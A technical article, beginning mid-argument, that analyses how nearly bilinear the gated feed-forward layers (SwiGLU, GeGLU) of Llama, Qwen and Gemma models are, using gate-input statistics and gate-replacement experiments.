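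σ(z) ≈ σ(m) + σ′(m)(z − m) + ½σ″(m)(z − m)².

If we drop the last term and multiply by b, the unit's activation becomes

[σ(m) − mσ′(m)]·b + σ′(m)·zb.

The first term is linear in x and the second is bilinear. If we append a constant 1 to the input, as Pearce and colleagues do to handle biases, the two terms together form one bilinear unit. So if each gate input in a layer stays within a narrow range, the layer computes nearly the same function as a bilinear layer with one extra input, wherever those ranges are centred.

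For a Swish unit with m = 3, the strength is 0.91 and the approximation is (1.088z − 0.407)b. At z = 3.2 the approximation gives 3.0753b, and the true activation is 3.0747b. This gate is far from bilinear by the strength measure, but its curvature is almost undetectable for z between 2.8 and 3.2.

What the approximation leaves out is ½σ″(m)(z − m)²b, so the remaining effect depends on the spread of the gate inputs and on the curvature at their centre:

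| Centre m (or −m) | σ″(m), Swish | σ″(m), GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.03 | −0.002 |

GELU's curvature turns negative closer to zero than Swish's and is most negative at ±2, according to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026). So GELU's curvature is larger in magnitude than Swish's around m = 2, but smaller around m = 1.

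To compare centres, we can divide the omitted term by the change that the bilinear term produces, σ′(m)(z − m)b. For Swish and a deviation of 0.2, this ratio is 10 percent at m = 0 and 0.3 percent at m = 3. The ratio is proportional to the deviation as long as the range stays narrow.

The linear term also matters when the gate inputs are centred on zero. Because h(z) is never negative, its average is positive, and that average contributes a fixed multiple of b to the non-bilinear part. For small normally distributed inputs, this contribution is a third of the non-bilinear part's mean square, because (E[z²])² is a third of E[z⁴]. Allowing the layer a linear term therefore reduces the gate's remaining contribution from 0.75s² to 0.5s² for Swish and from 1.9s² to 1.3s² for GELU. At s = 0.2, the remaining contribution is 2 percent for Swish and 5 percent for GELU.

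### Very large gate inputs

When |z| is large, the switch is almost fully on or off. A Swish gate gives 3.93 at z = 4 and −0.07 at z = −4. At a strength near 1, the two parts of the unit are nearly equal in size, so they add up to almost the full product zb if z is positive and almost cancel if z is negative.

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, describes gated layers with a ReLU gate as piecewise quadratic. The boundaries g_i·x = 0 divide the input space into regions. The same units are on throughout each region, so the layer is exactly bilinear there. SwiGLU and GeGLU approach this behavior as their gate inputs grow in magnitude. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, blame the quadratic growth for extreme activations and instability when training at low numerical precision.

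Strong gates can therefore leave the choice of hidden units as open as a bilinear layer does, provided that none of them switches. Take the pair of Swish units for x₁² + x₂² and the pair rotated by 45 degrees, with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2:

| Input | Original pair | Rotated pair |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 15) | 249.8 | 250.0 |
| (15, 5) | 249.8 | 200.0 |

Every gate input in the table has an absolute value of at least 5, so all the strengths are above 0.98. At (5, 15) all four gates are on, and the pairs agree to within 0.05 percent. At (15, 5) the second rotated unit has a gate input of −7.07, which turns it off and removes a fifth of the output. We can therefore distinguish the two pairs using large inputs only if those inputs fall on both sides of some gate's boundary.

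When they do, the evidence is very direct. Suppose that a single ReLU gate, that of unit i, turns on as the input crosses a boundary. The quadratic function on one side differs from that on the other by exactly

(g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i.

We can tell from the boundary which factor is the gate, so we can recover the whole unit from the change in the function, apart from the usual rescalings. A Swish gate switches gradually, but the same comparison works approximately far enough from the boundary on each side.

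Gate inputs spread widely around zero provide many such comparisons. With s = 10, only 19 percent of normally distributed gate inputs fall between −2.4 and 2.4, where Swish curves upwards. But half the inputs still turn the gate on and half turn it off, so the function over all inputs clearly distinguishes the units.

### A gate with adjustable sharpness

Swish, as Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) defined it in *Searching for Activation Functions*, has a parameter β:

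z·sigmoid(βz).

The general Swish gate is z·sigmoid(βz). At β = 0 the sigmoid is ½, so the gate is z/2 and the layer is bilinear. At β = 1 the gate is the standard Swish used in SwiGLU, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. The gate's strength is tanh(β|z|/2), and the small-input average becomes 0.75β²s².

| β | Strength at \|z\| = 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | z/2 (bilinear) |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | softer than Swish |
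| 1 | 0.46 | standard Swish |
| 1.702 | 0.69 | close to GELU, which has 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.91 | closer to ReLU |
| no limit | 1 | ReLU |

No value of β makes Swish, xσ(βx), exactly equal to GELU, xΦ(x). The factors σ(βx) and Φ(x) have the same slope at zero when β = 1.60. Hendrycks and Gimpel use β = 1.702 to approximate the whole GELU curve, and Ramachandran and colleagues say GELU is similar in shape to Swish with β = 1.4.

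Since z·sigmoid(βz) = Swish(βz)/β, a layer with any positive β is equivalent to a standard SwiGLU layer with gate rows β times as long and value rows 1/β times as long. The strength of the gate's effect depends only on the product βz, so multiplying β by some factor changes it as much as multiplying the gate input z by the same factor. Fixing β therefore doesn't limit which functions a layer can compute, though it may affect training.

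Model designers vary β. The *SwiGLU* operator in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging models, accepts it as a parameter and sets it to 1 by default. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use 1.702, according to Costello and Hsu (2025) in *What's actually different about GPT-OSS?*, and NVIDIA's *GPT OSS* documentation accordingly lists their activation as a gated "QuickGELU". Costello and Hsu also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the Qwen3 design with a separate, learned β in each layer. The learned value was 1.0 in the first layer, fell smoothly from 1.4 in the second layer to 0.4 in the second-to-last, and was 0.6 in the final layer. A Llama model showed the same pattern.

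A low β weakens the gate only if the gate inputs don't grow to compensate, so we can't tell from the learned values of β alone whether the later layers are closer to bilinear.

A larger β is equivalent to longer gate rows only if β is the same for every token. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a gate whose β varies by token, in models where a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward layers. β depends on the router's score for the token and can range from 1/3 to 3. At |z| = 1, the sigmoid's strength then ranges from 0.17 to 0.91, so with the same gate input, a unit can be almost bilinear for one token and nearly an on-off switch for another.

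## What gate inputs occur in LLaMA-family and Gemma models?

How strongly the gate acts depends on the values of its inputs. Most of the evidence comes from engineers trying to speed up models by skipping units with small outputs. They usually measure the gate output or the gated product instead of the gate pre-activation. None of the works discussed here gives figures for the pre-activations of Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 2 or Gemma 3. The most direct figures are for two very small SwiGLU models and the first Llama 7B.

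### Two small SwiGLU models

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* compares Swish with MemGLU, a gate function that peaks at an input of 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. It counts the gate inputs above 0.88 and measures their share of the summed squares of the gate outputs and of the gated products. The models come in two sizes, one with 9 million parameters and 512 hidden units per layer, and the other with 30 million parameters and 1,024 units. Each figure pools all layers and units over about a million tokens of text and is averaged over three training runs.

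| Model | Gate | Inputs above 0.88 | Their share of squared gate outputs | Their share of squared products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M | Swish | 2.7% | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| 9M | MemGLU | 5.2% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| 30M | Swish | 5.0% | 50.9% | 54.9% |
| 30M | MemGLU | 4.0% | 8.2% | 8.6% |

Products whose gate input is above 0.88 have an average squared size 35 times that of the other products in the 9M SwiGLU model, and 23 times in the 30M model. The MemGLU models have a similar share of gate inputs above 0.88, but those inputs contribute much less. The concentration in SwiGLU therefore comes more from Swish's continued growth than from an unusual number of large inputs.

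The gate's strength (the size of a unit's non-bilinear part relative to its bilinear part) is 0.41 at an input of 0.88 and rises at larger inputs. About half of the hidden vector's squared norm therefore comes from units for which the gate's curvature matters a good deal.

The typical unit is closer to bilinear. If the gate inputs were normally distributed around zero, the shares above 0.88 would imply standard deviations of 0.46 in the 9M model and 0.54 in the 30M model. The median gate input sizes would then be 0.31 and 0.36, giving strengths of only 0.15 and 0.18. Over all inputs, the non-bilinear part's mean square would be 13 to 18 percent of the bilinear part's.

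These estimates are rough. Under the same normal curves, inputs above 0.88 would account for 29 and 43 percent of the squared gate outputs. The measured shares are 34 and 51 percent, so the real positive tails are probably heavier. If the distributions are centred below zero, they must be wider than these curves to have the same share of inputs above 0.88.

We can also use the table to check the assumption that values are independent of gates. In the 9M model, inputs above 0.88 account for 34 percent of the squared gate outputs but 49 percent of the squared products, so values tend to be larger in magnitude when the gate input is high. Weighted by squared gate output, the mean square of the values is 1.9 times as large above 0.88 as below it in the 9M model, but only 1.2 times as large in the 30M model.

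Training appears to have spread the gate inputs out. For a fair comparison, the experimenters multiplied MemGLU by a constant so that its outputs initially matched Swish's in size. This constant depends on the spread of the gate inputs. If the inputs were normally distributed around zero, the constants of 0.604 for the 9M model and 0.699 for the 30M model imply initial standard deviations of about 0.28 and 0.39. Before training, less than 0.1 percent of inputs in the 9M model and about 1 percent in the 30M model would have been above 0.88.

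The 9M models trained on only 50 million tokens and the 30M models on 500 million, so gate inputs in full-sized models may have moved much further. Jiang and colleagues plotted the values passing through the feed-forward layers of a 7.9-billion-parameter SwiGLU model after 400 billion tokens and found very large maxima. These maxima are evidence of a long tail, but the plots do not isolate the gate inputs.

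### The first Llama 7B

The closest thing to a direct measurement in a full-sized Llama model comes from *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2023), which replaced Swish with ReLU in the original Llama 7B and trained the model on another 30 billion tokens. Afterwards, 62 percent of the entries going into the down projection were zero, so about 62 percent of the gate inputs were zero or negative. The histogram of gate inputs hardly changed during the extra training, so this is a reasonable estimate for the original Swish model too.

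From the same histogram, Mirzadeh and colleagues worked out that moving the ReLU's cut-off from 0 to 1 would turn off about 95 percent of the units. Together, the two figures divide the gate inputs into three ranges:

| Gate input | Share of inputs | Strength of a Swish gate |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 62% | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 33% | 0 to 0.46 |
| above 1 | 5% | 0.46 to 1 |

The positive tail resembles that of the 30M model, where 5.0 percent of inputs were above 0.88. So the small models may be roughly representative for positive inputs, despite being more than 200 times smaller.

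Llama's gates are open much more often than the activation functions in ungated models. After the same switch to ReLU, 94 percent of the hidden units in Falcon 7B, an ungated model that originally used GELU, were zero for a given token. In OPT 6.7B, which used ReLU from the start, the figure was 97 percent.

A normal curve that passes through both Llama figures has a mean of −0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.75. If the gate inputs followed this curve, their median size would be 0.53, which corresponds to a strength of 0.26. But two points are not enough to establish that the distribution is normal or how far the negative inputs extend. Most of the inputs are negative, and their strength could be close to 0 or close to 1.

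### Why a small gate output is ambiguous

Measurements of the gate output seem to fill this gap. In *CATS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 500 samples of web text and plotted the absolute values of the gate outputs in the first, middle and last layers. Most were close to zero. Their method sets a gate output to zero if its absolute value is below a threshold, and they found that a threshold of about 0.15 removes 70 percent of the outputs. They did not say which model or layer this figure comes from.

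It is tempting to conclude that 70 percent of the gate inputs are near zero, where the unit is almost bilinear. However, Swish also returns to zero for very negative inputs:

| Gate input | Swish output | Gate's strength |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.01 | 0.995 |
| −2.91 | −0.15 | 0.90 |
| −1.28 | −0.28 (the minimum) | 0.56 |
| −0.37 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

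A Swish output smaller than 0.15 in absolute value means the input is either between −0.37 and 0.27 or below −2.91. The strength is at most 0.18 in the first range and at least 0.90 in the second. Even with the outputs' signs, a negative output could come from either range, because every output between −0.28 and 0 comes from two different negative inputs.

A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.30 fits the 70 percent figure as well as one with mean −4 and standard deviation 2.4. If the values are independent of the gates, the non-bilinear part's mean square is 6 percent of the bilinear part's in the first case and 96 percent in the second.

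The histogram for the first Llama 7B makes the second distribution implausible, since that distribution would have 95 percent negative inputs and the histogram has 62 percent. If both figures held for one model, at most 38 percent of the inputs would be positive, so at least 32 percent would have to be negative inputs with small outputs. The histogram does not settle the question, because each of those inputs could be just below zero or below −2.91.

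The normal curve that we fitted to Llama 7B also disagrees with CATS. If gate inputs followed that curve, which has a mean of −0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.75, only 32 percent of Swish outputs would be smaller than 0.15 in absolute value. Either Llama 2 and Mistral differ considerably from the first Llama, or the gate inputs aren't normally distributed and more of them are close to zero or far below it.

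At least some units have gate inputs just below zero. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports clear cases in which a weakly negative gate input produces a negative gate output, which reverses the sign of the value it multiplies. A bilinear unit would also reverse the sign, whereas a ReLU gate would turn the unit off. These cases are evidence against treating Swish as a smooth ReLU for every unit, but they do not show how common such inputs are.

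### Which units carry the output?

Swish never falls below −0.28, so any gate output larger than 0.28 in absolute value must come from an input above 0.45. Very large activations, whether positive or negative, therefore usually require a positive gate input, and the sign of the value determines the sign of the activation.

Experiments with CATS give a rough idea of how many units matter. Llama 2 7B averaged 65.9 percent on eight benchmarks. With half of its gate outputs set to zero and no retraining, it averaged 64.3 percent. The average fell to 61.4 percent with 70 percent of them set to zero, and to 47.6 percent with 90 percent set to zero. The top 30 percent of gate outputs therefore preserve most of the model's performance, but the top 10 percent are far from sufficient.

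A unit's contribution to the layer's output, σ(z)(u·x)d, depends on more than its gate output. In *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the length of this whole contribution in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 131,072 tokens from Wikipedia. They omitted contributions shorter than a threshold, and looked for the largest threshold at which the omitted contributions would sum to a vector no more than a fifth as long as the layer's output. With a separate threshold for each layer, they could omit 67 percent of the contributions in Llama 2 7B but only 46 percent in Llama 3 8B, so the newer model's output seems to be spread over more units.

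In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the gated product, σ(z)(u·x), in more recent models. In Qwen3-8B, the product's distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, resembling a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides. In an ideal Laplace distribution, the largest 30 percent of entries account for 88 percent of the sum of squares. Keeping only the largest 30 percent of products at each token raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 3 percent in most of the models they tested.

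But the product can be peaked without the gate switching units off. An idealised bilinear unit multiplies two independent zero-mean normal variables, and their product has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Laplace variable. Kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power, is 3 for a normal variable, 6 for a Laplace variable and 9 for this product. A layer with no gate function could therefore have the same concentration of output in a minority of units.

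*Prox* also includes a comparison between choosing units by the size of their gate output, as CATS does, and choosing them by the size of their value. The perplexities below are for text from Wikipedia, with the given share of the feed-forward computation skipped:

| Model | Full model | 40% skipped, chosen by gate | 40% skipped, chosen by value | 50% skipped, chosen by gate | 50% skipped, chosen by value |
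|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.1 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 15.1 | 12.7 |

The gate output identifies the important units slightly better than the value does when the method skips 40 percent, but the value is clearly better at 50 percent. So the units that account for most of the output in these models aren't simply those with the largest gate inputs. A unit with a moderate gate input, and hence a moderate gate output, can contribute a lot if its value is large.

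The distribution of gate outputs also depends on the text, so measurements on one kind of text are only an approximate guide to another. In *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models*, Paul, Yi and Yang (2026) used sample text to set CATS thresholds to remove half of the gate outputs. In use, the thresholds removed only 43.9 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 45.4 percent in Qwen3 8B, which suggests that the gate outputs were somewhat larger than on the sample text.

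### Differences between layers

A model-wide average can hide large differences between layers. When Ma and colleagues applied a single threshold to all layers, the share of contributions below it decreased gradually from more than 99 percent in the first layer to just over 10 percent in the last.

The length of a contribution also depends on the value and on the down column, so we can't infer from this pattern that gates in the first layer have tiny inputs and those in the last layer have large ones. The same pattern would appear if the gate inputs were distributed identically in every layer but the down columns grew longer with depth.

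Paul and colleagues found that layers also differ in how much they depend on their small gate outputs. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the same share of gate outputs distorted some layers' outputs much more than others'. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, they adjusted the thresholds to allow for such differences, except in the last layer, where changing the threshold had an outsized effect on the generated text. These results are a reason to measure the gate inputs separately in each layer, but they don't show whether the sensitive layers have stronger gates.

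### Gemma and the Spark Transformer

The closest available measurement for GELU gates comes from a variant of Gemma 2 2B that You, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained on the same data and with the same procedure as the original. Their paper, *Spark Transformer*, plots the gate pre-activations in four of the model's 26 layers (0, 8, 16 and 24), at the first position of an essay and at position 1,000. In each case, the distribution over the layer's hidden units is close to normal.

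A near-normal shape is expected before training, when each gate input is a sum of many random terms. Its survival through training is a real finding, and it makes the normal approximation more credible for GeGLU layers. The variant differs from Gemma in several ways, though:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Spark Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Input coordinates that the gate projection reads | all 2,304 | 1,024 |
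| Input coordinates that the value projection reads | all 2,304 | the other 1,280 |
| Hidden units per layer | 9,216 | 13,824 |
| Units kept at each token | all | about 8% |

The last difference matters most. Before applying GELU, the Spark Transformer calculates the mean and standard deviation of the gate pre-activations at the current token. It then subtracts the mean plus 1.4 standard deviations from each pre-activation and sets any negative results to zero. The near-normal distribution describes the pre-activations before this step. After it, GELU receives zero for about 92 percent of the units and a positive number for the rest.

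This step also makes the centre of the distribution arbitrary. If we add 5 to every gate pre-activation at a token, the mean and the threshold both rise by 5, and the inputs to GELU stay the same. Training therefore doesn't directly favour one centre over another. In Gemma, adding 5 to every pre-activation would open almost all of the gates. So even if we read the centre off the Spark Transformer's histograms, we would learn little about Gemma's.

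The spread of pre-activations in the Spark Transformer is also unlikely to match Gemma's exactly. With a normal distribution of standard deviation s, the Spark Transformer's active units receive an average GELU input of only 0.45s, because subtracting the threshold removes most of each large pre-activation. The model would need a wider distribution to give those units inputs as large as Gemma's gates might receive. The Spark Transformer paper shows the spread only in graphs, so we can't assign a definite strength to these gates either.

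If the gate inputs in a GeGLU layer were normal around zero with a standard deviation of 0.54, as estimated for the 30M SwiGLU model, the mean square of the non-bilinear part would be about 37 percent of the bilinear part's. That is roughly twice the figure for Swish at the same standard deviation. The non-bilinear part would therefore be relatively larger in Gemma than in Llama if their gate inputs were similar, but we have not established that they are.

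### Many units in one histogram

All of these distributions combine many hidden units, and most also combine many tokens. But whether a single unit is nearly bilinear depends on how its own gate input varies from token to token, which can differ considerably from the combined distribution. Suppose the gate inputs in a layer are normally distributed around zero. Each unit's gate input might range over the whole distribution, or it might stay at its own fixed value. The histogram would be the same in both cases, but in the second the layer would be linear.

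The variance of the combined distribution is the variance of the units' means plus the average variance within a unit. If the combined standard deviation were 0.5 and four fifths of the variance came from differences between units, a typical unit's own standard deviation would be only about 0.22. For a Swish unit centred on zero, the curvature term at a typical deviation would then be about 11 percent of the bilinear term, compared with 25 percent if the unit ranged over the whole distribution.

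Each Spark Transformer histogram covers a single token, so it shows how gate inputs vary across units at that token but not how any one unit's input varies across tokens. RoShift reports medians for each unit, but they describe gate outputs. A median just below zero could therefore reflect inputs just below zero or strongly negative ones, since Swish maps both to small negative outputs. Measuring the gate's strength properly would require the mean, spread and tails of each unit's pre-activation over many tokens, along with the sizes of the corresponding values.

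## How much does a trained model rely on the gate's nonlinearity?

Gate inputs show how far each unit is from bilinear, but not how much this difference affects the model's predictions. Researchers measure that effect by changing the gate function and seeing how the loss changes. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If the loss rises by 0.05, the model typically gives that token about 5 percent less probability.

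### Turning TinyLlama into a bilinear model

Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama into a bilinear model. They steadily lowered β in the general Swish gate, z·sigmoid(βz), from 1 to 0 while training on 120 million tokens of web text. At β = 0, each layer computes exactly its bilinear part. They then trained the model on 280 million more tokens. A control model had the same extra training with β fixed at 1.

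The bilinear model ended with a loss about 0.05 above the control's, and the gap was still shrinking. The extra training used only 0.013 percent as many tokens as the original training's 3 trillion, and the team tried only one schedule for β, so a smaller gap is probably achievable.

An earlier version of the experiment, in *Weight-based Decomposition*, shows why the control is necessary:

| Model | Extra training | Validation loss |
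|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | none | 2.559 |
| Control with Swish gate | 105M tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105M tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500M tokens | 2.354 |

After 105 million tokens, the bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than the control's. It was lower than the original TinyLlama's, but the new text differed from TinyLlama's original training data, and the control improved much more just by adapting to it. After 500 million tokens, the bilinear model's loss was within 0.06 of the control's earlier loss, which had already levelled off.

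In this version, Pearce and colleagues also tried setting β to 0 in a single step, and the model reached the same final loss as with a gradual change. The losses in the table measure how well the model can do without the non-bilinear part after adapting. The loss immediately after a single-step switch would measure how much the original model relied on that part.

The title of the appendix describing the later experiment, "Your transformer is secretly bilinear", overstates the result. The experiment shows that a SwiGLU model can become bilinear with a small increase in loss, not that it was already bilinear. The losses also don't show whether each hidden unit kept its role. The 2024 paper itself warns that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably.

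### Training without Swish or GELU from the start

The oldest comparison in transformers is Shazeer's from 2020. All the models had the same number of parameters and learned to fill in missing stretches of text:

| Feed-forward layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ungated, ReLU | 1.677 |
| Gated, sigmoid | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 |
| Gated, ReLU | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer achieves 0.029 of SwiGLU's 0.041 improvement over the ungated ReLU layer, so most of the benefit comes from the product and less than a third from Swish. These are single runs, but SwiGLU and GeGLU also beat the bilinear layer in four shorter runs per design, by 0.016 and 0.018. After fine-tuning, the bilinear model scored slightly lower than SwiGLU on the GLUE language tests (83.8 against 84.4) and slightly higher on exact answers in the SQuAD reading test (83.8 against 83.4).

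A more strongly nonlinear gate isn't necessarily better. ReLU is further from the linear function z/2 than Swish or GELU at every nonzero input, yet Shazeer's ReLU-gated model barely beat the bilinear one. ReLU gates also did worse in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), where 223-million-parameter models had losses of 1.806 with SwiGLU, 1.807 with GeGLU and 1.832 with a ReLU gate.

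Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. With equal amounts of data, the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear model, 1.332 for a ReLU gate and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6 percent less data to match the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the gap nearly disappeared (1.337, 1.337 and 1.336) because the bilinear model processes more text in that time. More efficient code for the gate function could restore the gap.

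Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, found an even smaller gap on the same stories with a four-layer model: 1.9065 for bilinear and 1.9042 for SwiGLU. The gap was larger for their image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the bilinear network had a loss of 0.567 and an accuracy of 84.6 percent, compared with 0.361 and 86.8 percent for SwiGLU. The effect of leaving out the gate function therefore depends on the task.

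The largest of these comparisons is in the blog post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, which tests a model built almost entirely from polynomials. This required replacing the softmax function in attention as well as Swish. The variant with both replacements needed about 4 percent more data to reach a loss of 3.0 at roughly 500 million parameters. The post compares all four combinations of the two attention designs and the two feed-forward designs, which separates the effects of the two replacements. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed "basically the same", and the change to attention accounted for the extra data.

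That result is uncertain. The polynomial variants did much worse at a smaller size, which the author attributes to settings tuned for ordinary attention. The author personally estimates that polynomial attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than softmax.

The MemGLU gate, which falls back towards zero at large inputs, changes sign when its input does. A MemGLU layer without biases therefore gives the same output for x and −x, like a bilinear layer but unlike a SwiGLU layer. Yet in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, models trained with MemGLU from the start had a loss 0.006 lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.004 higher at 30 million. Small language models evidently don't need a feed-forward layer that distinguishes x from −x, though MemGLU's gate is still curved, whereas a bilinear layer's is linear.

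### Changing the gate without retraining

The same paper also altered the gates of finished SwiGLU models. It reduced the gate's output at large positive inputs in three ways and measured the loss without any further training:

| Change to the positive tail | Rise in loss, 9M model | Rise in loss, 30M model |
|---|---|---|
| Capped | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Smoothly attenuated | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Removed | 0.40 | 0.96 |

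The loss rose in all three training runs at each size. In the 30M model, removing the tail multiplied perplexity by 2.6.

The interventions show that trained models rely on large gate outputs. A bilinear layer would also have these, because its gate, z/2, keeps growing at large positive inputs. Capping the tail therefore makes Swish less like the bilinear gate there, so these figures don't measure how much worse the model would get if it were made bilinear.

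Replacing Swish with ReLU is more informative. Both functions contain the linear term z/2, so for a given input, the swap changes only the non-bilinear part of each layer. It raises the gate output by |z|·sigmoid(−|z|), which is at most 0.28.

This small change reduced full-sized models to about chance accuracy. Lee and colleagues made the swap as a baseline for CATS, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 65.9 to 35.3 percent for Llama 2 7B and from 69.9 to 32.3 percent for Mistral 7B. Random guessing would score about 34 percent. By comparison, setting the smallest half of Llama's gate outputs to zero lowered its average by less than two points.

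One likely reason is that the ReLU errors all have the same sign. If the swap raises unit i's gate output by e_i on average, it applies the fixed matrix W_o diag(e) W_u to x and adds the result to the layer's output. This error doesn't average out over tokens, and it occurs in all 32 layers, so later layers also receive distorted inputs.

We can't infer from the ReLU result what would happen with z/2 as the gate. The table shows the size of the error in the gate output for each replacement:

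| Size of the gate input | ReLU instead of Swish | z/2 instead of Swish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 1.93 |

Swish is closer to the linear function z/2 than to ReLU when the gate input z is smaller than ln 3 (about 1.1) in absolute value. Most positive gate inputs in the first Llama 7B were in that range. But the error from replacing Swish with z/2 grows without limit as inputs get larger, and the few large inputs can account for much of a layer's output.

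A project on encrypted computation came closer to testing the two parts separately. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a server to run a model on data it can't read, but it supports only addition and multiplication, so engineers have to approximate Swish and GELU with polynomials. Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *SPA*, kept z/2 exactly and approximated only the remaining even function, which is ½h(z) in the earlier notation. They left the weights unchanged and tested the approximations in ordinary, unencrypted models:

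| Target for the largest gate error | Llama 3.2 3B accuracy | Gemma 4 E2B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| exact gate | 63.31% | 55.48% |
| 0.01 | 62.64% | 55.49% |
| 0.001 | 63.41% | 55.44% |
| 0.0001 | 63.36% | 55.40% |

An approximation error of 0.01 may slightly hurt Llama's performance, while finer approximations make almost no difference. All three approximations have little effect on Gemma. Dropping the polynomial entirely would leave the bilinear part, but the error would be far larger, reaching 2.47 at a gate input of 5. The polynomials also have to be fairly complicated. To stay within 0.01 of Swish, Li and colleagues use degree 6 for gate inputs between −5 and 5, and degree 30 for inputs between −20 and 20.

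None of the works discussed here reports the loss of a trained SwiGLU or GeGLU model immediately after its layers are replaced with their bilinear parts.

### How well could a quadratic function imitate a gated layer?

A layer's best quadratic approximation differs from its bilinear part. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the quadratic function with the smallest mean squared error when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The method works for gated layers because averages such as E[σ(z)·b·x_j·x_k], where b is the unit's value, reduce to integrals over the single variable z.

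Belrose and Rigg tested the method on an ungated ReLU network with one hidden layer that classified handwritten digits. The quadratic approximation explained over 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. The result is encouraging, but digits are a favourable case because a mixture of normal distributions describes them well. Even for digits, the exact quadratic formula for such a mixture took too much computation, so they started from a simpler approximation and improved it by gradient descent.

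For a single Swish unit, we can estimate the error directly. Suppose that the gate input z and the value b are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. The best quadratic approximation to Swish(z)·b is then

½(z + E[h(z)])·b.

This is the bilinear part plus the linear term that the average of h contributes. The table gives the mean squared error as a share of the activation's own mean square:

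| Standard deviation of z | Bilinear part alone | Best quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 9% |
| 1 | 30% | 18% |
| 2 | 43% | 22% |

For wider distributions, the error of the best quadratic is at most about 22 percent. The two small SwiGLU models had estimated standard deviations near 0.5, so a quadratic might reproduce about 90 percent of a typical unit's mean square in these models. Heavy tails would make the approximation worse.

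An approximation that is good by this measure can still worsen a model's predictions. The effect on perplexity varies greatly between layers and models, at least in ungated transformers. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with the best-fitting linear function. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7 percent. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9 percent for layer 10 to 513 percent for the first layer. If gated models vary as much, we could infer little about any particular layer from an average over layers.

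Balogh also replaced four layers of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear functions and trained the model further on 118 million tokens. Perplexity ended 10.2 percent below the original model's, but the same kind of training without any replacement lowered it by 14.8 percent, so the replacement still hurt performance. Only a version with a learned switch between linear and nonlinear computation beat this control, lowering perplexity by 17.3 percent.

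### Why retraining makes such a difference

Changing the gate function in a trained model leaves the other weights suited to the old one. Some of the damage is easy to repair. At a gate input of 3, Swish gives 2.86 and z/2 gives only 1.5, but doubling the length of the unit's down column removes almost all of the difference. This adjustment is enough if the unit's gate input stays near 3.

A unit whose gate switches on and off is harder to convert. At an input of −3, Swish gives −0.14, while z/2 with the down column doubled acts like a gate output of −3. Changing the lengths of the weight vectors can't correct this and also match Swish at large positive inputs, so training has to change the directions of the rows or move part of the computation to other units. The low final loss of the bilinear TinyLlama shows that training can find such solutions, but it doesn't show how much each unit had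 to change.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* gives a similar explanation for its own results. Models adapt to the gate function they are trained with, so a new function hurts performance little if it is there from the start and a lot if it is introduced later. Adapting a trained model to a new function takes more than brief fine-tuning, though. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their ReLU versions of Llama 2 and Mistral for 500 steps with a method that targets 1 percent of the parameters, and neither model regained its original performance.

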